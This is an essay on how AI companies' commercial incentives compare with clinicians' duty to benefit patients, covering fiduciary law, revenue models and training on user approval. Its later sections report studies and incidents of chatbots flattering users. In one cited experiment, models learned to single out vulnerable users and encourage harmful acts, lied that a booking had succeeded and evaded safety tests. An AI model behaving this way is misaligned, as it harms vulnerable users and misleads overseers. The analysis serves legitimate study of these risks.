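# Commercial incentives of AI developers and the duty of health professions to benefit patients

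## What clinicians owe patients and what AI companies owe investors and users

Doctors, nurses and therapists have a duty to act for the good of their patients. The companies that develop AI models have no equivalent duty, though millions of people now use their products to ask about symptoms, medicines and distress. Many use a general-purpose chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others use a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant, and some encounter AI through a clinic or insurer. All of these products have to earn money, and how they do so may affect the information patients receive or the care they get. How serious this concern is depends partly on what clinicians and companies owe.

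### The duty to benefit and the duty not to harm

The usual vocabulary comes from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), in which the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles for medicine: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. Beneficence is the duty to act for the patient's good, and non-maleficence is the duty not to harm the patient. The Belmont Report, a 1978 statement of ethics for American research on human subjects, had treated avoiding harm as part of beneficence. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* recounts that Beauchamp and Childress separated the two because they thought our duties not to injure people were stricter than our duties to help them. Non-maleficence cannot forbid all harm, because surgeons cut people open. The Ethics Centre's *Big Thinkers Thomas Beauchamp James Childress* explains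 it as a bar on unnecessary or unjustified harm.

Everyone has to avoid injuring others, but philosophers disagree about who has to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes Bernard Gert's view that duties to help come only with particular roles, such as a doctor's. The more common view is that strangers also owe each other some help when one risks serious loss, the help is necessary and likely to work, and the burden on the helper is small compared with the good it does. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have just taken an overdose. The company can show an emergency number with almost no effort, so on the common view it would seem to owe at least that, whatever business it is in. It is much less clear whether the company owes any concern for how the user is doing next month, since that sort of concern normally belongs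 to a professional role.

Professional codes set out clinicians' duties to patients. The American Medical Association's *Opinion 1.1.1 Patient-Physician Relationships* (2026) requires physicians to put patients' welfare above self-interest and obligations to others. The first general principle in the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2002) is "Beneficence and Nonmaleficence." The general principles are aspirational, and the association enforces a separate set of numbered standards.

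Doctors owe patients more than an honest shopkeeper owes customers, and the ethics council of the American Medical Association attributes this to the patient's dependence. A sick person needs the physician's medical knowledge and means to use it, usually cannot check the advice, and so has little choice but to trust. The physician responds by publicly committing, generally through an oath, to use that power for the patient's good. The council calls the resulting obligation a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty, owed by someone trusted with power over another person's affairs, to put that person's interests before their own. It is stronger than a duty of care, which is a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A driver, for example, owes pedestrians a duty of care but does not have to put their interests first.

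The council also argues that care is poorly suited to ordinary markets because people who need treatment cannot easily go without it or replace it with something else. Much of this reasoning also applies to a person who describes chest pain to a chatbot at night. That person may be just as frightened as a patient and just as unable to judge the answer, but the clinician's commitment is missing because no one at the company has taken an oath to the user.

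### Conflicts of interest, and how medicine handles its own

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as income, could sway judgment about a primary one, such as the patient's health. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, adopted a definition like this in its 2009 report on the subject. The chapter that contains it, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, draws on a 1993 article by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. The legal scholar Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, objects that the concept had a clear meaning in law and public policy long before Thompson and the Institute explained it.

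A doctor who owns a share of a scanning centre and sends a patient with back pain there has a conflict of interest. The patient's welfare is the primary interest and the doctor's income from the centre is the secondary one. The conflict exists as soon as the doctor both owns the share and decides who needs a scan, even if this patient does need one and even if the doctor never thinks about the money. Saying that the doctor has a conflict describes the doctor's situation and is not an accusation of wrongdoing.

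Doctors sometimes find this unfair and ask people to judge their motives, or at least their actual decisions, instead. The National Academies chapter explains why that wouldn't work well. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and a serious attempt would intrude on many people's privacy. Influence can also work without the decision-maker noticing, and research suggests that even small gifts can have an effect. Most patients lack the knowledge to judge clinical decisions, and experts may be able to do so only after harm has occurred. Many of these decisions are also close, with respectable reasons on each side. The committee considered most secondary interests legitimate within limits. Policies concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship.

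Medicine has many of these conflicts. Under fee-for-service pay, a doctor earns more by doing more, whether or not the patient needs it, while a fixed payment per patient rewards doing less. The American Medical Association calls both wilfully excessive and wilfully inadequate treatment unethical. Drug and device companies pay doctors for talks, advice and research. The scanning centre is a case of self-referral, in which a doctor sends patients to a business that the doctor profits from. Salaried doctors avoid some of these conflicts but answer to employers who have budgets to meet.

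Against these conflicts medicine uses several tools of unequal strength.

- **Disclosure** tells patients and the public about the interest. In the United States drug and device makers must report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes them. The conflict itself remains, and the patient has to work out how much to discount the advice.
- **Prohibition** removes the conflict. American federal law bars doctors from referring Medicare patients for many services to businesses in which they have a financial stake, with exceptions, and makes it a crime to pay for referrals in federal health programmes.
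- **Licensing and discipline** give the other rules force. A medical board can end a doctor's career, and a patient can sue for malpractice.

Doctors still have financial conflicts of interest, and fee-for-service pay remains lawful and common. But a patient who suspects a doctor of ordering tests for money can complain to a body that starts from the rule that the patient comes first.

### What a company owes

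A company's directors also have fiduciary duties, but they owe them to the corporation and its stockholders. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the ultimate purpose of directors' decisions is to advance stockholder value, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, an article by the law firm Wilson Sonsini on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Contract law holds the company to its terms of service, which the company wrote. Consumer law forbids deceptive and unfair practices, and negligence law may impose a duty of care. These laws limit what a company may do to users, but none requires it to put their health first.

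The old rule for sales was *caveat emptor*, "let the buyer beware". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the moral question behind it with a customer who wants sprinklers for a grove of evergreens, when only a drip-hose will water the roots. Salespeople have not traditionally seen it as their job to refuse such a sale. For medicines, governments decided long ago that this rule was inadequate and put inspectors and licensed pharmacists between buyer and seller.

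Some AI companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must, under section 365 of the Delaware Code, balance the stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. Those people include customers, according to a practice note from the legal publisher Practical Law (2020). But under the same section, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Section 365 Duties of directors*, this requirement does not give the directors a duty to any of those people, so a user harmed by a chatbot cannot sue them for balancing these interests badly.

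The Delaware Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors on July 29, 2026, in a dispute over the sale of a company. When control of an ordinary corporation is sold, its directors generally have to seek the best price for stockholders. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, the court held that this rule does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation, and it dismissed all the claims against the directors under the statute's safe harbour. The public benefit form therefore lets directors give up profit for users' sake but does little to make them do so.

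Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, is a public benefit corporation. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), its founders believe that safety and commercial success go together because a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A separate trust helps choose the board, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company expects the trustees to focus mainly on long-range issues such as catastrophic risk. Management presumably handles everyday matters, such as what Claude tells someone about an antidepressant. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26, is an application to sell shares to the public, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that new pressure for profits will test the company's founding commitment.

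The term "conflict of interest" is hard to apply to an AI company because the definition assumes that someone has already accepted the patient's welfare as their primary interest, as doctors do when they take up the role. A company can reply that its primary interest is its business, that users know this, and that it therefore has ordinary commercial motives and no conflict. That reply is reasonable for a company that sells spreadsheet software. It weakens as a company invites people to share their test results or their grief, because the company is then asking for the kind of trust that made doctors' financial interests a concern.

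### Whether medicine's ethics can transfer

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of these closely resembled the principles of Beauchamp and Childress. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that the resemblance was misleading. He thought that principles work in medicine because of the conditions around them, and that AI development lacks those conditions.

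Clinicians share a common aim, the patient's health, and have fiduciary duties that formalise it. AI developers build systems for courts, insurers and advertisers, and have no equivalent of a patient whose interests come first. Medicine also has centuries of argument about what a good doctor does, and institutions such as ethics committees that turn a phrase like "do no harm" into rules for particular cases. Software engineering's codes are short and abstract, and Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, one of the field's main professional bodies, had little effect on the everyday decisions of engineers and students. The medical profession can also punish its members, whereas an engineer expelled from the association can go on working as an engineer.

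Mittelstadt considers the objection that hospitals also face commercial pressure, but calls the similarity to AI companies superficial, arguing that strict regulation keeps hospitals from sacrificing patients to profit. The American Medical Association's ethics council is less optimistic about its own profession. It describes a medicine dominated by large institutions, cost-containment and markets, and asks how doctors can earn trust in systems that often seem designed to frustrate their commitment to patients. The difference between hospitals and AI companies in this respect seems to be one of degree.

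A better reply to Mittelstadt starts from the paper's own account of medical history. Medicine acquired many of its controls late, after disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI development may have lacked such controls in 2019 only because the field was young. The reply is stronger for AI that answers health questions than for AI in general. AI in general has no single equivalent of the patient, because its uses range from sentencing software to insurance pricing to chatbots, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a mole looks dangerous is plainly in the patient's position. The chatbot's developers could adopt medicine's aim of benefiting patients and hire people already trained in its norms. Principles can also be of some use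 before anyone enforces them, because employees can cite them when they object to a decision.

This reply addresses the missing aim and history fairly well, but not the missing sanctions, which are probably the larger part of the problem. Mittelstadt also reports a meta-analysis which found that a code changes behaviour only where an organisation embeds it in its culture and actively enforces it. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, and others have since proposed giving developers fiduciary duties.

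### What each source of revenue rewards

"Commercial incentive" is too coarse a term, because a company that earns money from subscriptions has different incentives from one that earns it from advertising. Two common measures are engagement, which is how much people use a product, in messages, minutes or days of use, and retention, which is the share of users who come back after a set time.

| Source of revenue | Who pays | What it rewards |
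|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The user, at regular intervals | Retention, renewals, and free users who start to pay |
| Advertising | The advertiser | Engagement, since longer use leaves room for more adverts; clicks and purchases |
| In-app purchase | The user, item by item | Spending per user, and the number of users who buy anything |
| Sales to institutions | A clinic, hospital, insurer or employer | Signed and renewed contracts, and so whatever the buyer counts: staff time, costs, accuracy |

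A company that sells flat-fee subscriptions needs users to renew, but it has no direct reason to want long conversations. Every answer uses computing power that the company pays for, so a subscriber who sends a thousand messages a month earns it less than one who sends ten, provided both renew. Advertising does give a company a direct reason to want long conversations. In-app purchases bring in money when a user wants something badly enough to pay for it, which in a companion app may be when the user is lonely. But investors may value a young company by the size and growth of its audience, so engagement can matter to it long before it brings in any money.

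When an institution buys the product, the patient is not part of the transaction. The vendor has to impress the buyer, often with accuracy figures. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026) points out that these figures usually describe a model's average performance over many cases and do not show whether any patient ended up better off. Clinical research has the same weakness. In one review the paper cites, only 18% of randomised diabetes trials had a main outcome that matters to patients, such as stroke or amputation. The others relied on substitutes that researchers could measure more quickly.

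None of the measures in the table's last column is the patient's health. Health may well improve when these measures do, since people tend to keep paying for things that help them, but people disagree about how often one improves without the other.

### The clinicians' charge, and the reply

In *Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), three senior American psychiatrists, Frances, Reynolds and Alexopoulos, argue that the design of chatbots puts companies' profits in conflict with users' interests. They write that the most fundamental goal of all chatbot programming is to maximise screen time, because screen time determines profits and stock prices. They say this leads to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good. They grant that a chatbot's validation can help people with milder problems, but consider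 it extremely dangerous for people with delusions, mania or suicidal thoughts. They accuse the companies of releasing chatbots without testing them for such patients, consulting mental health professionals or monitoring for harm afterwards. A follow-up in the same magazine, *Misguided Values of AI Companies and the Consequences for Patients* (2025), concluded from OpenAI's conduct that growth takes priority over user safety whenever the two conflict.

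Both articles are opinion pieces that claim more than they demonstrate, and neither gives revenue figures. The first says that chatbots work to increase advertising revenue, although ChatGPT carried no advertising when the article appeared. It is also generous to medicine. The psychiatrists write that doctors who did harm almost always did so through ignorance or excessive zeal, and not from "crass commercialism", but the profession's rule against wilfully excessive treatment suggests otherwise. The follow-up reports that OpenAI later introduced a model that independent tests found significantly safer, then relaxed some of its protections when users complained that it felt cold. That episode supports only a weaker version of the charge that "growth wins" every time.

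In *Dual Public Health and Regulatory Dilemmas of "Relational" Artificial Intelligence*, Peoples and Blumenthal-Barby (2026) make a more careful case about AI that simulates emotional support, companionship or intimacy. They accept that it may have therapeutic benefits, but warn that it also risks reinforcing delusions, encouraging self-harm and creating emotional dependence, in which reliance on a chatbot displaces other people or is hard for the user to reduce. They argue that companies under pressure to keep users engaged often resist regulation, so bodies insulated from the market should set the rules. The four-page article appeared in NEJM AI in January 2026, though some press reports, including Harrison Dupré's *Doctors Warn That AI Companions Are Dangerous*, place it in the better-known New England Journal of Medicine.

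Peoples, an emergency physician, told Harrison Dupré that AI companies do not want to hurt anyone, but that they regulate themselves and answer mostly to their customers. Customers ordinarily punish bad products, but if many of them are emotionally dependent on a product, they will demand more of what made them dependent. Peoples had in mind August 2025, when OpenAI replaced a warm, flattering model with a cooler one, then quickly reversed course after attached users protested in distress.

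The obvious reply is that these users are adults who chose a product, came back to it, and objected when the company took it away. People do not usually do this with something that does them no good, and patients return to good doctors too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what an informed and competent person chooses is generally the best evidence of what that person values. Overriding the choice for the person's own benefit is paternalism. Even philosophers who allow some paternalism require a substantial and preventable harm, an intervention that will probably prevent it, benefits that outweigh the risks, and no gentler way of getting the same result. A ban on companion apps for adults would have trouble meeting these conditions, while a warning or a prompt to take a break after several hours would meet them more easily.

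But the argument depends on the words "informed" and "competent", and illness can undermine both. A person in a manic episode may return to a chatbot forty times in a day. People can also become attached without having chosen to. Peoples cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, in which only about 6.5% of members said they had gone to a chatbot looking for emotional companionship. An unplanned attachment can still be good, as most friendships are, but a person's decision to start using the product is weak evidence that they consented to what came later.

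Return visits are weak evidence for either side, because people come back both to what helps them and to what they cannot give up. Ending visits can even be a sign of benefit, since a patient who recovers from depression may stop needing a therapist. A good therapist counts that as success, but the same person would appear in a company's retention figures as a lost user, indistinguishable from someone who left because the product didn't help.

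## How user approval and return visits shape a chatbot

Companies use ratings and retention figures to see how well a chatbot is selling, but they can also use them to change the chatbot. What users liked last month then affects what the chatbot tells the next person about a medicine. This can go badly even if nobody disregards patients, because the process has several steps and the patient's good can be left out at any of them.

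### From a rating to a released model

A user with bipolar disorder might tell a chatbot that she feels well and will stop taking her lithium tomorrow. A candid chatbot would urge her to talk to her prescriber first, because stopping suddenly can bring on a relapse, while a flattering one would congratulate her on listening to her body.

She may give the answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and she may or may not come back the next day. Any rating comes within seconds, probably weeks before anyone could know how stopping turned out. Most people rate nothing. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's general-purpose chatbot. The hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. So the company learns what pleased a small group of people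 at the time, which may differ a good deal from what helped most of them.

Next the company turns the ratings into a reward signal, a score used in training to make a model more likely to give some answers than others. Users can't rate every possible answer, so engineers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate new ones. Han and colleagues' reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals because users seldom put a heart on them, and filtering the data barely helped. A reward model with this bias might well score the candid answer about lithium below the congratulations.

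OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. The model writes several responses to a prompt. OpenAI scores them with reward signals, then updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the result. A company can protect patients during training by giving correctness and safety enough weight, but it can unintentionally undo that protection by adding a new signal that dilutes the others.

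The company then runs an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. These tests tend to be short and to report averages. Meta typically gave each version of its social chatbots to 10% of traffic and measured the results over one week, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). A one-week test would miss a relapse in the fifth week. A relapse in the first week would hardly change an average over many thousands of people, and might appear only as one user who stopped writing.

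Finally, managers choose a version to release. They have precise figures on ratings and use. They may also have a tester's or clinician's opinion that something is wrong, but that is much harder to quantify.

### How training enlarges a small preference

It may seem that a slight liking for flattery among raters would produce only a slightly flattering chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically why the effect can be larger. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model on people's judgments.) In an idealised version of this training, the new probability of each answer follows a simple rule:

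new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is how strongly training pushes a model towards high scores. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model endorses a user's mistaken belief in 20% of its answers, and that the reward model scores every endorsement one point above every correction. Training then raises the share of endorsements to about 40% at β = 1 and about 65% at β = 2. If corrections score higher, training lowers that share instead. Training can't amplify endorsements that a model never makes, so firm medical knowledge partly protects a model.

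Shapira and colleagues trace whether agreeing or corrective answers score higher to the people who rate them. For each pair of answers, one agreeing with the user's error and one correcting it, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, then average over the pairs. If the average is positive and the reward model fits the ratings well, the reward will favour agreement. Counting how often raters prefer agreement is not enough, because a few corrections they strongly prefer can outweigh many agreeing answers they only slightly prefer.

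They also tested public reward models on factual quiz questions to which they had added a user's wrong guess or objection. For each prompt, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they picked the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement became more common on those prompts as the number of candidates grew, and less common on the rest. So training on approval does not always produce flattery, and on most of these questions it discouraged flattery. But people probably care more about being right about their own illness than about a trivia answer, which could make them either more eager for the truth or more upset by it.

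Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy is greater when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person often shares the mistake in the prompt. Chatbot users who press thumbs up are rating answers to their own questions, unlike paid raters, who judge other people's conversations.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing sycophancy, this one changes the trained model least. But it requires a reliable detector of agreement and someone who knows which beliefs are false. In the lithium case, that person would have to know that the patient's plan is dangerous, which could not be learned from the ratings.

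### When flattery pays with only a few users

So far the model has treated everyone alike, but a chatbot can also learn to answer different people differently, which creates a problem that averages don't show. In this invented example, 98% of users are ordinary and prefer candid answers, while 2% are vulnerable and prefer flattery. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

| How the chatbot answers | Ordinary users' rating | Vulnerable users' rating | Average |
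|---|---|---|---|
| Candour for everyone | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.788 |
| Flattery for everyone | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.508 |
| Flattery for the vulnerable only | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

Flattering everyone is a bad policy even for a company that cares only about ratings. Of the three policies, flattering only vulnerable users gets the best ratings, but it beats candour by just 0.014, and the 2% of users who are vulnerable bear all of the harm. Ordinary users would notice nothing, and a manager reading the A/B test would see a small improvement and no complaints.

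The harm depends on the chatbot's ability to tell users apart. If it had to treat everyone the same way, it would score better by being candid unless more than 30% of users were vulnerable. If it can identify vulnerable users from what they write or what the product remembers about them, it scores better by flattering them, however few they are. It could even mistakenly flatter almost one in twenty ordinary users and still score better than if it were candid with everyone.

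A safety signal would change the answer in this example if it detected flattering replies to vulnerable users and lowered the score of each by more than 0.7.

### An experiment with simulated therapy clients

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on whether training would find a policy like this. The experiment mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. The researchers trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes answers labelled good more likely and answers labelled bad less likely. Many training methods need a rater to compare two answers to the same prompt, but KTO needs only a label of good or bad on a single answer, which a thumbs up or thumbs down provides. In each round, the researchers collected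 conversations with the latest version of the model, labelled them and trained it again. They stopped when the ratings no longer rose.

The users were all simulated, and language models wrote their backgrounds and supplied the ratings. In the setting called therapy-talk, a user describes a temptation, such as taking drugs, and says they badly want to give in. The model's replies were almost entirely sound at first, but when every user rewarded encouragement, it began within a few rounds to encourage drug use, theft and violence.

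The researchers then made only some users exploitable in this way. The background text for those users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the text for the others suggested they could make up their own minds. With just 2% of users exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and give appropriate advice to the rest. The result held when the researchers replaced the hints about gullibility with other differences between the groups, so the model did not need hints of vulnerability to identify the exploitable users.

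Two remedies partly failed. Mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training did little to reduce harmful replies, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in a separate setting, where the chatbot had to book travel with a faulty tool, filtering stopped it from lying that a booking had succeeded, and it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

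Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed the problem. When only 2% of therapy-talk users were exploitable, the trained model scored about the same as the original, presumably because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered harmful replies. The researchers also had a model trained with 10% exploitable users write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified encouraging the harmful behaviour by appealing to the user's well-being, so a reviewer who sampled the reasoning might find it caring.

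The experiment's main limit is that the researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful encouragement. It shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users, but not how many real patients would behave like them. Many people with an addiction would surely resent a therapist who told them to give in to it. Therapy-talk also involved a single reply, whereas real users can return the next day and change their minds about the advice. Williams and colleagues answer that a very small exploitable minority is enough to make a model harmful, which their 2% result supports. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, also became harmful under the same kind of training, though even those are small compared with the models behind popular chatbots.

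### Training on the behaviour of real users

Companies have used feedback from real users to make chatbots more engaging. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs a companion app, did this. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so the company based its labels on what users did. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing after it, and as not engaging if the user pressed the button for a different reply.

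Chai trained a reward model on these labels but did not change the chatbot itself. The chatbot generated several candidate replies to each message, usually four, and the reward model selected the one the user saw. According to Irvine and colleagues, this lengthened conversations by up to 70%. They also followed groups of new users for thirty days to compare three reward models with no reward model.

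| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models Irvine and colleagues tested, the one that lengthened conversations most was the worst at bringing people back. Avoiding replies that users disliked raised retention twice as much, with hardly any effect on length. This counts somewhat against the idea that companies keep users mainly by keeping them talking, since some of the gain may have come from making the chatbot less annoying. But the study measured use and ratings, not whether people were less lonely after a month. The paper is also rough, with an "X" in place of some numbers.

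Han and colleagues went further and trained the chatbot itself on user reactions. They chose heart reactions partly because these correlated with retention. The odds that a user was still active in the second week were 8% higher when the share of their first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher. The team trained three versions that differed only in how much weight hearts received alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, the version with a moderate weight got 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight on hearts, and the version with the heaviest weight got 28% more.

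The paper's summary describes this as a gain made while maintaining helpfulness and safety. But helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, though only slightly in the moderate version, and safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. Giving hearts too much weight also led to closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because users often give a heart as they say goodbye.

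Nie and colleagues, a different Meta team working on AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, came to distrust this kind of signal. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so a model trained on these ratings learns to flatter. Users also tended to approve of the concrete answer that followed a clarifying question, but not the question itself. That bias would matter in health conversations, because a good clinician who hears "I feel dizzy" asks several questions before offering an explanation.

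The team concluded that such signals were unsuitable for training the model directly, so it used them only to help sort examples and relied mainly on trained annotators. But it asked the annotators which reply was more engaging, and it judged each release by how often and how much people used the product. Seven of the eight versions released between 2024 and 2025 raised engagement, by as much as 19.4% among active users. The eighth did badly after the model had learned to write replies that the reward model scored highly but people didn't like. The team then set limits to prevent a repeat, which made engagement a more reliable target. Separate safety checks screened out dangerous content, but a reply can pass these checks and still be bad for a lonely person who has been chatting for six hours.

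### OpenAI's update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a company favouring usage data over expert doubt is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI, it combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

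By OpenAI's own account, its checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call."

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs. Four employees said that the version, known internally as HH, won its A/B test because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure but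 does not say that HH improved the return rate, so that claim rests on the employees' statements.

The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. The objection that managers overruled was fairly specific if the employees are right, but vague if OpenAI is.

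On either account, OpenAI gave usage data more weight than experts' doubts. Neither account suggests that anyone intended to harm users, and the company began withdrawing the update within three days, after users complained loudly and mocked its flattery. There is also no evidence that OpenAI gave the model a revenue target. It trained the model partly on user approval and then judged it partly on usage. Both measures matter commercially, but the people who chose them could sincerely have thought they reflected the product's quality.

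The rollback did not fully remove the sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, describing its behaviour as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG, from late March, and point out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. By their account, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. This left users in distress with a chatbot that was still too agreeable.

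OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." How much this helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. The obvious long-term measure is whether people come back, and Meta's researchers had picked hearts as a reward partly because hearts predicted return visits. Asking users a month later about their sleep, their mood or whether the advice worked out would come closer to what a clinician wants to know.

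### Code Orange and after

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 its default model. It was safer and less warm than GPT-4o, validated users less, and pushed back against delusional thinking. Users who were attached to GPT-4o protested. By mid-October, Altman was saying that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The goals in a linked memo included a 5% rise in daily users before 2026.

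The 5% rise was a business goal, and no published evidence shows that OpenAI turned it into a reward signal. A company can also gain daily users by making its product faster or more accurate. The episode is relevant to patients because of the reported link between slow growth and the safer model. An employee who read that message had a reason to make the chatbot warmer, but no comparable figure for how many people the cooler version had helped.

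Hill and Valentino-DeVries report the company's reply that it aims for "healthy engagement." Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that OpenAI builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and pays attention to whether they return because returning shows that the product is useful. But the phrase implies that engagement can also be unhealthy, and a count of daily users includes both kinds. To show that a rise in use was healthy, OpenAI would have to look separately at the people whose use rose most and find out how they were doing.

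The commercial pressure continued. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. The memo covered speed, reliability, personalisation and the range of questions the chatbot could answer, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would delay its advertising plans to concentrate on the product. The company thus put off a source of revenue to improve quality, though personalisation can also give a model more of the information it needs to tell one user from another. OpenAI still missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was struggling to keep subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

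A coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, 2026, for records on sycophancy, user retention, advertising and health data (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). Eight attorneys general announced lawsuits against the company on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). If OpenAI's internal documents become public, they may show how much HH raised the return rate and how plainly testers had described its problems.

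## How companion apps hold users who say goodbye

People often leave a general-purpose chatbot once they have an answer. Companion apps sell the conversation itself, so their owners care more about when it ends. Some users say goodbye before they leave, as they would to a person, which gives the chatbot one more reply in which to keep them.

### What a longer conversation is worth

Companion apps earned $150 million from mobile users in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Most owners do not publish the sources of this money, and the FTC, the American consumer protection regulator, has ordered companies with companion products to report their earnings by source. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Talkie and its sister app Xingye, does publish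 a breakdown. According to its draft prospectus for a Hong Kong share listing, adverts brought in 75% of the two apps' revenue in 2024 and 60% in the first nine months of 2025. Most of the rest came from subscriptions, and about 5% from in-app purchases.

MiniMax earns most of its advertising revenue when a user views or clicks on an advert, so a longer session can bring in more money immediately. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that Character.AI, another large companion app, charged a flat $9.99 a month for extras such as voice calls. Longer sessions therefore bring in more subscription money only if they lead people to sign up or renew.

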